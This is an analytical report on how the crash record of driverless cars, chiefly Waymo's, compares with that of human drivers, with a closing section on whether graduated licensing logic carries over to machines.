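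Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made their own count of crashes for IIHS, starting from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA when an automated vehicle crashes. Many of the reported incidents are trivial. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and crashes in which a person was driving. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police to each one.

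Teoh and colleagues concluded that 159 of the crashes were, or might be, worth reporting. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That rate of 1.28 per million miles is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo itself found, although Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported crashes or adjust for differences in the streets driven.

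Teoh and colleagues thought their count was conservative, because only 68% of the crashes they considered reportable had recorded police involvement. But so did 16% of the 577 crashes they considered too minor. Altogether, police were involved in about 180 crashes, slightly more than the 159 counted. If the same proportions hold for Waymo's driverless cars, those cars had about 83 crashes known to the police, and the reduction would be 59%, which is still large but smaller than the published 68%.

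The study is not completely independent of Waymo. Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist of good practice for such comparisons, and the study uses Waymo's own mileage figures. But a false mileage figure could not easily explain the result, because Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to hide an injury rate equal to the human benchmark.

Missing crash reports are a more realistic worry, because Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, did not fully report a crash involving a pedestrian. Waymo replies that NHTSA can investigate failures to report, and that the sensors on Waymo's cars detect collisions a human driver might ignore.

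### Which crashes the cars avoid

The reductions vary greatly by type of crash. The table shows how many injury crashes Waymo's benchmark predicts for human drivers over 271.3 million miles, and how many Waymo's cars had.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
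| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. A car has more control over whether it hits the vehicle ahead than over whether it is hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues separated the two cases. In front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars struck another vehicle twice and were struck 13 times. Per mile, they struck others 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also struck 40% less often, but with only 13 crashes that difference could be due to chance. The figures don't support the idea that odd braking makes Waymo's cars more likely than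 usual to be hit from behind.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same pattern across all operators. In a rear-end crash between two vehicles, one strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers as a whole do both equally often. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended.

Jang mainly studied what share of crashes belongs to each type, which doesn't require knowing the mileage. A large language model sorted companies' crash descriptions into the categories that NHTSA uses for human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was between 23% and 46% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was between 19% and 56% as large.

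A low share doesn't show that such crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers have 20 turning crashes and 80 others over some distance, and a machine has 20 turning crashes and 160 others. Turning crashes make up 20% of the human total but only 11% of the machine's, even though both have the same number. Jang's result is useful because it agrees with Waymo's reductions per mile, but it could not establish those reductions alone.

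The study's model was poor at recognising when the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. It matched the form's record of where the vehicles made contact in only 7 of 26 such cases, apparently because it followed the wording of operators' descriptions. Jang therefore used the contact record for the rear-end result. In 237 of 512 crashes where the form named a police agency, nothing in the description suggested that anyone would have called the police. Anyone who judges severity mainly from these descriptions, as Teoh and colleagues did, may therefore count too few crashes.

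### Why San Francisco looks best, or worst

Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but Teoh and colleagues found that city had the smallest reduction of the three with enough driving to compare. The rates below are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo's cars, 2021–24 (Teoh and colleagues) | Human drivers (Teoh and colleagues) | Reduction |
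|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 | 1.27 | 75% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 | 1.73 | 78% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 0 | 1.42 | Too few miles |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | No service | Not studied | None |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

The two human crash rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this. Much of the rest is presumably because Waymo's cars drove mostly within San Francisco in the period studied, while the human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' comparison drove across a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's benchmark better matches the streets its cars used, but it depends more on modelling.

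San Francisco strongly affects the overall result because it accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. In the other four cities together, the reduction is 73%, compared with 82% overall.

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Its cars have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the percentage reduction from the human rate is larger in San Francisco because the human rate there is more than three times that in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is more useful to a city official who wants to know how often the cars will hurt someone, while the percentage reduction is more useful for judging what would happen if people drove those miles instead.

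Austin has the lowest injury rate of the five cities, despite its high rate of reported crashes in Jang's insurance data. Many of those crashes may have been minor. Teoh and colleagues found that the crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but they based this on two crashes in about half a million miles.

City averages also combine different kinds of road. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 48% of the driverless cars' crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Human drivers had a fifth of their crashes on roads with a limit above 45, and the driverless cars had none. These shares don't measure how safe the cars are at each speed, but they do suggest that most of the evidence comes from slow streets.

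### Empty cars and newer cars

A driverless taxi is often empty, so fewer people can be hurt when it crashes. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that 44% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone when the car had passengers, but only 14% did when it was empty. If crashes of empty cars had injured someone as often as crashes with passengers did, there would have been about 56% more injury crashes, and Waymo's 82% reduction would be roughly 72%. This estimate is rough because trips with passengers may use different roads, at different times, than empty trips.

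Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%. This is good evidence that the cars have fewer violent crashes. An empty car also benefits the public, provided that driving without passengers doesn't add much traffic.

Others object that the benchmark includes old cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggested that the results might look less impressive beside new cars with modern driver-assistance features. Insurance claims can partly test this objection. A peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re and co-written by Waymo researchers (Di Lillo et al., 2024) found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims over 3.8 million miles.

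A second study by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, added a comparison with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of these newer cars. For property damage, the reductions were 88% and 86%. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference, although a 2021 model is no longer new. The claims data also give some evidence of fault, because people claim against a driver's liability insurance when they hold that driver responsible. But neither study is independent of Waymo.

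Knowing whether Waymo has measured the average correctly would not settle whether even a careful driver in a new car is the right standard.

### Too few miles for deaths

Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, so it groups them with serious-injury crashes. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Even if they had been in only two, the difference could be luck, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time.

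Waymo also points to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. When its engineers put the software in place of the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. When they put it in place of the other driver, it avoided 82%. Software that obeys the speed limit and doesn't drink would be expected to avoid many crashes that people start, so the second result is more informative. But both results cover only situations that were fatal with human drivers, so they cannot reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

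Waymo's totals combine all its software releases, though more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026.

### What a crash count leaves out

If a driverless car drives past cones into a closed lane but stops before hitting anyone, the trip slightly lowers the company's crash rate because it adds miles without a crash, even if it endangered road workers. Waymo breaks down its public results by city, severity and type of crash, but not by whether there was construction nearby, so the results cannot show whether its cars crash more often around roadworks.

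The count also leaves out crashes that a Waymo car may have helped to cause without touching anyone. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and the two vehicles behind it collide with each other, Waymo excludes the crash to be consistent with police records, which do not include vehicles that made no contact. Waymo does count a collision with the stopped car. The count omits delays to other traffic, including ambulances.

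### Other companies' vehicles

Companies in the United States must report their driverless vehicles' crashes to NHTSA, but not how far the vehicles drive. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the public can't calculate how often other companies' vehicles crash per mile.

Teoh and colleagues found that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten crashes that a person might have reported to the police, including those with a human supervisor on board. That count doesn't show how often Zoox's cars crash unless we also know how far they drove. Ten crashes in two million miles would be a higher rate than for human drivers, while ten in ten million miles would be a lower rate than Waymo's.

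They counted 41 such crashes involving Cruise cars with no human driver inside, before Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Of these, 29% were side-on collisions, compared with 17% of Waymo's, and a smaller share than Waymo's were rear-end collisions. The streets may explain these differences just as well as driving skill, since 78% of Cruise's crashes happened in San Francisco, compared with 39% of Waymo's.

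The way researchers select crash reports can also leave out almost every company but one. On the form for a driverless crash, Waymo writes that there was no driver or operator, while Cruise wrote that there was a remote one. Jang found that selecting only the forms with no operator would yield 455 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 and one from all other companies. A result that seemed to describe driverless cars in general would be almost entirely about Waymo.

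The same lack of mileage data prevents a fair comparison with Tesla's robotaxis and with driverless trucks. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles by month and place, and to separate miles driven with a human supervisor from miles driven without one. Trucks would also need their own benchmark, since they are heavier than taxis and do much of their driving on freeways. American reporting rules don't cover Baidu's driverless taxis in China, so comparing them with Waymo's would require Chinese crash and mileage records and a human benchmark for the same streets.

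## Where does comparing a machine with a human driver mislead?

Comparing how often machines and human drivers hurt someone is sound, and it provides the best evidence that Waymo's cars are safe on city streets. But likening a machine to a human driver misleads people if they expect it to be good at whatever a good driver finds easy, or treat its mistake as a single driver's mistake.

### Hundreds of lifetimes of experience

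In September 2026, Waymo described its 270 million driverless miles as "over 300 human lifetimes of driving". In March, it had equated 170 million miles with 200 lifetimes, which works out to 850,000 miles per lifetime, or about 13,500 miles a year for 63 years.

This claim has some merit. An event that a person meets once in a lifetime of driving has happened to the fleet about 320 times, and Waymo can use what one car recorded to improve all the others.

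But the fleet gained most of that experience on the streets of five metropolitan areas. In a single lifetime, a person probably drives on freeways, in snow and past hundreds of roadworks. Most people also learn to drive passably within a few thousand miles, because they already know what a road worker is and why he might be waving. They use the same knowledge when they meet cones in a layout they have never seen. A person's good record in town is therefore evidence of abilities she will also use elsewhere, but a machine with a good record there may have learned to handle little else.

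Researchers call this unevenness "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes it as high competence in some areas and high error in others, and cites a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on some tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that people monitor their own performance and correct course, which makes their weaknesses less harmful. For example, a driver confused by a road layout usually notices and slows down.

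Several experiments have tested whether people allow for such differences when they judge a machine. The machines were chatbots and similar tools, not cars.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked 222 people to predict how other people would do on test questions, and 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do. Both groups expected more failures on the questions that people find hard. The predictions accounted for 39% of the variation in human performance but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's, because a question's difficulty for people had almost nothing to do with whether ChatGPT got it right.

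Dreyfuss and Raux also showed participants one success or failure and asked them to revise a prediction about another question. A success on a hard question raised expectations of ChatGPT by roughly 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy question lowered them more than a failure on a hard one, though the effect of difficulty was weaker. These inferences are sensible about a person, since someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add. The experiment used the ChatGPT of 2023, and later models' failures may be closer to what people expect.

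Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the harm such inferences can do. Suppose one AI can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve an advanced problem may give it all her mathematics, including the elementary calculus it gets wrong. A user who trusts the weaker AI only with arithmetic avoids those errors.

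To see whether this happens with real systems, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of people estimating the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, then revising the estimate after seeing its answer to a different question. They trained software to predict these revisions, compared the predicted beliefs with what eight language models got right, and scored the match from 0 to 1. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best score, 0.569, for a user who hands over any question she thinks the AI will probably answer correctly. It had the worst score, 0.379, for a user who demands 99% confidence, because people who had seen it succeed became too sure of what else it could do.

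The second result is fragile. The weakest model scored 0.392 with the same cautious user, barely better than GPT-4, and the beliefs were software estimates of what people would think after seeing one answer. The result supports the modest conclusion that making a system more capable does not guarantee that people can tell where to use it.

A later experiment found less evidence that people judge machines by what humans find difficult. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen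 it fail on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with unhumanlike weaknesses if the pattern of those weaknesses is easy to see. Calculators are an example, since nobody expects one to hold a conversation. In the experiment, the pattern was fairly easy to see because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty.

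The bids also changed little with the error rate. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents to someone who had seen one error in ten and 25 cents to someone who had seen five, but the average bids were 27 and 21 cents. In Lee and See's terms this is low resolution, although some participants may have doubted their own ability to write the tool's instructions.

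People also expect a machine's choices to resemble their own. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems. Their predictions were closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's.

This evidence suggests that a passenger's sense of what ought to be easy is a poor guide to what a driverless car can do, though it doesn't show how uneven the car's abilities are. Waymo's record suggests the same. Its cars rarely have injury crashes at intersections, yet some drove into closed freeway lanes, which most people would find easier to avoid than a collision at a busy intersection.

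### "Human error causes 94% of crashes"

NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary by the statistician Santokh Singh, reports on a sample of 5,470 crashes that represented about 2.2 million nationwide. Investigators went to the crash scenes between 2005 and 2007 and normally assigned each crash one "critical reason". They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or the weather in 2%, and in the rest they did not know. Supporters of automation often cite the 94% figure and infer that removing the human driver would prevent nearly all crashes.

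A critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, and often the last failure in a chain. Singh warned readers not to interpret it as the cause of the crash, or as a finding of fault. Suppose a car with worn tyres enters a wet bend too fast and crashes, and the bend's warning sign had fallen down. An investigator would probably record that the driver was going too fast for the curve, although good tyres or a standing sign might have prevented the crash. Investigators also inspected the vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily miss a mechanical fault.

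Even with a perfect count of human errors, we could not tell how many crashes a machine would avoid. People did nearly all the driving in the years surveyed, so nearly all the driving errors had to be theirs. A survey of crashes also leaves out the far more numerous times a driver noticed a hazard and dealt with it. A machine would have to deal with those hazards too.

Singh's breakdown is more useful than the total. Among the crashes assigned to drivers, 41% involved recognition errors, such as distraction or not looking properly, and 33% involved bad decisions, such as speeding or misjudging a gap. Another 11% involved poor control of the car, and most of a further 7% involved sleep. A machine should be good at avoiding some of these errors, but it has no automatic advantage with others.

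IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) uses the same survey to estimate how much difference this makes. It supposes that every vehicle on the road drives itself, with sensors that never fail, but takes the same risks as people. Such vehicles would avoid about a third of crashes: the 23% that resulted only from failures of sensing and perceiving, and the 10% that involved a driver incapacitated by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep. Most of the others involved some further error, and in about 40% of all crashes a driver had planned or decided badly, for example by speeding.

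The estimate of a third could prove too low, because engineers can also make a car obey the speed limit and keep its distance. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes suggests that its cars do more than see well. But the estimate is generous in one respect, because it allows for no new errors by machines. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system struggled to identify her, but seeing her well would not have been enough, because it also failed to predict that she would cross in front of it and didn't take the right evasive action.

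Automation removes the driver's errors, but the people who write the software, draw the maps and repair the cars can still make mistakes. The British government therefore drew a doubtful inference in a June 2026 press release, which noted that drivers contribute to 88% of collisions and claimed that self-driving technology "could cut out human error altogether" (WiredGov, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026).

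### Safer than the average driver

Waymo compares its cars with "an average human driver". That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. These few dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate, so most drivers are safer than the average. A machine can therefore have a lower crash rate than the average and still drive worse than an ordinary sober adult.

Counting incapacitated drivers in the human average makes little difference to Waymo's injury record on city streets. If they are involved in 10% of injury crashes there, as they were in IIHS's national sample, leaving those crashes out lowers the human rate from 3.77 to about 3.4 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 80%. Careful drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as the average to match the fleet's rate of 0.67. The choice of benchmark matters more for deaths, since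 drunk drivers are involved in about three in ten American road deaths. It would also matter a great deal for a company whose cars were only slightly safer than average.

Britain has chosen a higher standard than the average human driver. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to frame principles that will make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The wording is close to the British legal test for careless driving, which is driving worse than one would expect of a competent and careful driver. The standard is therefore based on how people ought to drive rather than how they drive on average.

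Under the draft principles, the standard becomes a list of behaviours, which *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups under vehicle control; anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards; obeying traffic rules; interacting with other road users; and adapting to road conditions. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The government intends to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

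The British standard is closer to what a passenger would want, but it is much harder to measure. Nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, because no database records how carefully people drive when they don't crash. In 2022, Waymo's researchers tried to solve this by modelling an imaginary driver who is never impaired and is always watching the developing danger. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, this driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. That lead is far smaller than the software's lead over the average driver, and Waymo built both the software and the model it was compared with.

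### The case for a low bar

A strict safety requirement can lead to more deaths if it keeps useful machines off the road. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled many possible futures, which differed in how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Early release saved more lives in the short term in nearly all of these futures, and more in the long term in all of them. In many cases, the long-term difference exceeded half a million lives.

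Self-driving cars that are slightly safer than human drivers prevent some deaths immediately, and if driving experience helps engineers improve them, they become much safer sooner. Refusing them because they will still kill some people means accepting the larger number of deaths that human drivers cause.

The number of lives self-driving cars save depends on whose driving they replace. Suppose 100 people each drive a million miles. Ninety of them have one injury crash each and the other ten have six each, so the average is 1.5. A machine that is 10% safer than average would have 1.35 crashes over the same distance, which is still more than most of these drivers have.

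| Who switches to the machine | Injury crashes in total | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 150 | None |
| Everyone | 135 | 10% fewer |
| Only the ten dangerous drivers | 104 | 31% fewer |
| Only the ninety safe drivers | 182 | 21% more |

A machine that is safer than the average driver can still make the roads more dangerous if the first people to buy it are cautious drivers who are safer than the machine. If people use driverless taxis mainly after drinking, even a mediocre machine could do a lot of good.

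A regulator also could not apply a 10% rule to deaths. By the method Kalra herself used with Paddock, demonstrating a 10% improvement would take about 51 billion miles, or some 250 years at the pace of Waymo's fleet in the first half of 2026. In practice, a regulator would have to allow cars that seemed about 10% safer, and some of them would be less safe than human drivers.

The argument also assumes that early release leads to steady improvement. It may instead lead to a crash that ends the programme, as happened at Cruise. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis.

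Kalra and Groves are right that waiting for near-perfection is hard to defend, but a regulator can admit a machine in some places before others. A fleet that is far safer than people on city streets and unproven on freeways can start on the streets. That secures much of the early benefit without asking anyone to accept a machine only marginally safer than people. The British Act seems to leave room for this. Besides setting a standard for the vehicles, it requires the safety principles to aim for roads that are safer overall with automated vehicles than without them.

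### One fault in every car

When one person drives into a closed lane, nobody bans other drivers from the road. So it can seem unfair to ban a whole fleet from California's freeways because a few of its cars entered construction zones.

On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an odd angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo explained that its software had wrongly predicted how a vehicle at that angle would move. Two human drivers could both have misjudged the pickup's movement, but the first driver's mistake would be little reason to expect the second's. The first Waymo collision was a strong reason to expect another because both cars ran the same software.

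Cars that share software can crash as often on average as human drivers and still be more dangerous to depend on, because their errors can happen all at once. Suppose 1,000 people meet a confusing new sign one morning, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading it. On average one will, and the chance that more than five will is less than 1 in 1,000. Now suppose 1,000 cars share software that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading the sign. The average is still one error, but about once in every 1,000 such signs all the cars will misread it, and the rest of the time none will. A city's ambulances could cope with the human drivers' errors but not with a thousand at once.

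Miles without a failure prove less when they repeat situations that the software has already handled. If 1,000 cars running the same software each pass the same 500 signs correctly, the log will contain half a million successes, but the software has faced only about 500 separate tests. By the rule of three, the chance that it fails on the next new sign could still be as high as 0.6%.

Shared software has the advantage that one correction reaches every car. Waymo began installing a fix for the towed-truck fault on December 20 and finished on January 12. No safety campaign could correct a habit in every human driver in a month. The software correction also lasts unless a later update reintroduces the fault.

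A company that claims its fleet has 300 lifetimes of experience is treating the fleet as a single driver. That is fair for much of the fleet's knowledge, but the company must then also treat a fault in one car as a fault in that driver.

### The driver is partly somewhere else

Waymo calls its hardware and software "the Waymo Driver". The name fits SAE International's definitions, under which the system does all the driving as long as remote workers only answer questions. Waymo's staff can tell a car which way to go around an obstruction, but the system controls the steering and braking.

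A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how much the service can still depend on remote staff. The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. With lights out across much of the city, so many cars sent requests at once that staff answered late. Cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

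A company with enough remote staff for normal days can be badly short when many cars need help at once. In 2023, Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, said that remote staff assisted its cars 2–4% of the time. If 1,000 cars each need help 3% of the time, independently of one another, an average of 30 will need it at once, and 45 workers will be enough more than 99% of the time. If a blackout raises the share to 10%, about 100 cars will need help at once and more than half of them will have to wait, even though the software is no worse than the day before.

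A passenger in an automated car also trusts its maps and maintenance. The car may misjudge a junction because someone mapped it wrongly, or miss a cyclist because nobody cleaned a sensor. A human driver does some of this work herself without thinking of it as driving, such as wiping a dirty windscreen or noticing that the brakes feel soft.

British law assigns these duties to an operator. According to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, a vehicle that can drive itself for a whole journey must have an operator that keeps it roadworthy and responds to incidents such as breakdowns. It is therefore more accurate to say that a regulator approves the car and its operation together than the car alone. If a company takes its vehicles to a new city and hires another firm to run the depot, or doubles the number of cars for each remote worker, its earlier record describes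 a slightly different system.

### What the comparison is good for

There is a strong case for comparing machines with human drivers on the harm they cause, because a broken leg is the same injury whether a person or a machine caused it. Waymo's injury crashes would sound alarming to anyone who didn't know that human drivers would have had more than five times as many. Without a human benchmark, people tend to judge a machine against perfection, and they may then keep the human driver even when the machine is safer.

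A city that wants to know how many injuries a driverless fleet prevents should compare it with how people would otherwise have made those trips. If they would have driven, the average driver, including drunk and tired ones, can be the right standard. But some may not have driven at all, and a driverless taxi that replaces a train journey can add risk even if it is safer than any human driver.

The comparison is also useful in law. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman propose that legislatures recognise a "computer driver" that owes other people the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would be responsible for any driving that would be negligent in a person. An injured cyclist would then have to show only, for example, that the car ran a red light. Under product liability law she might have to prove that the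 design was defective, which can mean paying experts to examine the software.

Under Widen and Koopman's approach, being far safer than people overall doesn't excuse a machine's occasional errors. The same rule applies to people. A motorist who runs a red light and injures someone can't escape liability by pointing to 40 years without an accident. The rule wouldn't prevent a company from deploying a machine that is safer on average, but the company would have to pay for the harm when its machine drives carelessly. A company with few such crashes could afford to.

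The human standard is less suitable as an upper limit on what the law expects. A car with laser sensors can detect a pedestrian on an unlit road before any person could see her. If it fails to brake because of a software fault, the manufacturer could argue that a careful human would have hit her too. Such cases would still need product liability law.

The duty of care avoids the main fault of the other comparisons because it concerns what a driver did in one situation, not the driver's average performance. A careful person does not drive past cones into a lane where people are working, and 300 lifetimes of safe driving on other roads would not excuse a driver who did.

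## Does the logic of the learner driver's licence apply to machines?

The logic of the learner's licence applies only in part to machines. The skills new drivers build in easy conditions help them in harder ones, but a self-driving car's daytime driving may do nothing to improve its driving at night. People can still learn something about the car from its daytime record, and keeping it out of harder conditions limits the harm it can do before they know more.

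### Two ways a restricted licence could work

Graduated licensing has three stages. A novice with a learner's permit may drive only under supervision. An intermediate or provisional licence lets her drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers. A full licence removes these limits. All 50 American states adopted such laws between 1996 and 2011, according to NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011). The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2014) noted that every state except New Jersey applied them only to drivers under 18.

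The limits on night driving and passengers belong together, because young people often drive at night for fun, with friends in the car. Young drivers have most of their night-time crashes between 9 p.m. and midnight (Penn State, 2023), so a curfew that starts at midnight misses them.

AAMVA, the American association of motor vehicle administrators, gives two reasons for the system: novices improve their skills, and they do so where the risk is lower. These reasons lead to different predictions. If the restrictions only keep novices away from danger, crashes should fall only while the restrictions last. If easy driving also builds skill, drivers who went through the system should still be safer once they have a full licence.

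### What happened to young drivers

Cochrane's *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, a systematic review whose searches ended in 2009, found 34 studies. Crash rates fell in every place studied. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year (range 8% to 27% across five studies), and injury crashes fell by a median of 21% (range 2% to 46%). The reviewers could not say which parts of the programmes had the biggest effect.

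Fatal crashes per head of population can fall among 16-year-olds simply because fewer of them are driving. The Insurance Journal (2005) reported IIHS figures showing that the rate per head had fallen for this age group, but the rate per licensed driver had not. For every 100,000 licensed 16-year-olds, 73 were in fatal crashes in 1993 and 74 in 2003. IIHS's Susan Ferguson said the main reason for the fall was that fewer people were getting a licence at 16. The figures included states without graduated licensing, so they are only indirect evidence about its effects.

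Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) studied what happened when the restrictions ended. They analysed fatal crashes across the United States from 1986 to 2007, comparing programmes that limited both night driving and passengers with having no such programme. The table uses the figures in their abstract, which appears in the State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011).

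| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Difference with a strong programme | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 26% lower | 35% lower to 16% lower |
| 17 | 36.9 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher |
| 18 | 46.2 | 12% higher | 1% higher to 23% higher |
| 19 | 44.0 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher |

Across all four ages, the rate was 3% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Applying the percentages to the average rates suggests that the increase at 18 and 19 cancels nearly three quarters of the reduction at 16 and 17, but this estimate is rough because the figures for 17 and 19 are uncertain.

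The result seems to count against the idea that restricted driving builds lasting skill, since 18-year-olds should have become safer if it did. But some of them may never have been through the programme. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* reports a suggestion that young people wait until 18 to avoid the restrictions. If they do, a strong programme would leave more complete beginners among 18-year-old drivers, and the crashes of that age group would tell us little about the skill of those who had started at 16.

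Later research makes this explanation more plausible. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed 136,643 young people in Ohio, where drivers under 18 face both graduated licensing and compulsory training. Those who got their licence at 18, and so avoided both, had the highest crash rates. They may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they drove. In 2025, the Governors Highway Safety Association was still planning a project to find out why late starters crash more (*Causal Factors Associated with Higher Crash Rates Among Young Drivers*).

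An Australian restriction on new drivers had lasting effects. New South Wales banned first-year drivers under 21 from carrying several young passengers between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Such trips had accounted for a fifth of first-year drivers' road deaths. *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers* (Moore and Morris, 2024) found that the ban more than halved the crashes it targeted and also reduced crashes earlier in the evening. Purdue University reports that drivers continued to have fewer night-time crashes with several passengers in their second and third years, when the ban no longer applied to them. A ban on one rare kind of trip can hardly have taught anyone to drive better. It seems more likely that teenagers formed different habits, and habit formation has no obvious counterpart in a machine.

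The newest evidence comes from Queensland, where learners under 25 must log 100 hours of supervised driving before moving on to two provisional stages, P1 and P2. Newstead, Gao and Rampollard (2025), in *Review of Queensland’s Learner Driver Program*, used licence and crash records from 2007 to 2023. Learners were the least likely to crash. Crash risk fell during the first year of driving alone, but was generally highest in the first year of P2, when fewer restrictions apply. This would be expected if the restrictions work mainly by limiting exposure. However, the study measured P1 in six-month periods and P2 over a full year, which may explain some of the difference.

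The Queensland data also suggest that the kind of practice matters. Drivers who had used a professional instructor had 23% lower odds of a crash in their first six months of driving alone. Logging more hours did not seem to help, but most learners recorded just over 100, so any effect would have been hard to detect. Newstead and colleagues also compared provisional drivers' crash rates, relative to those of fully licensed drivers, across states. The relative rates in Western Australia, which requires 50 hours of practice, were four to six times those in Victoria and New South Wales, which require 120. The extra 70 hours are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the states differ in other ways. Victoria, for example, does not give provisional licences to anyone under 18.

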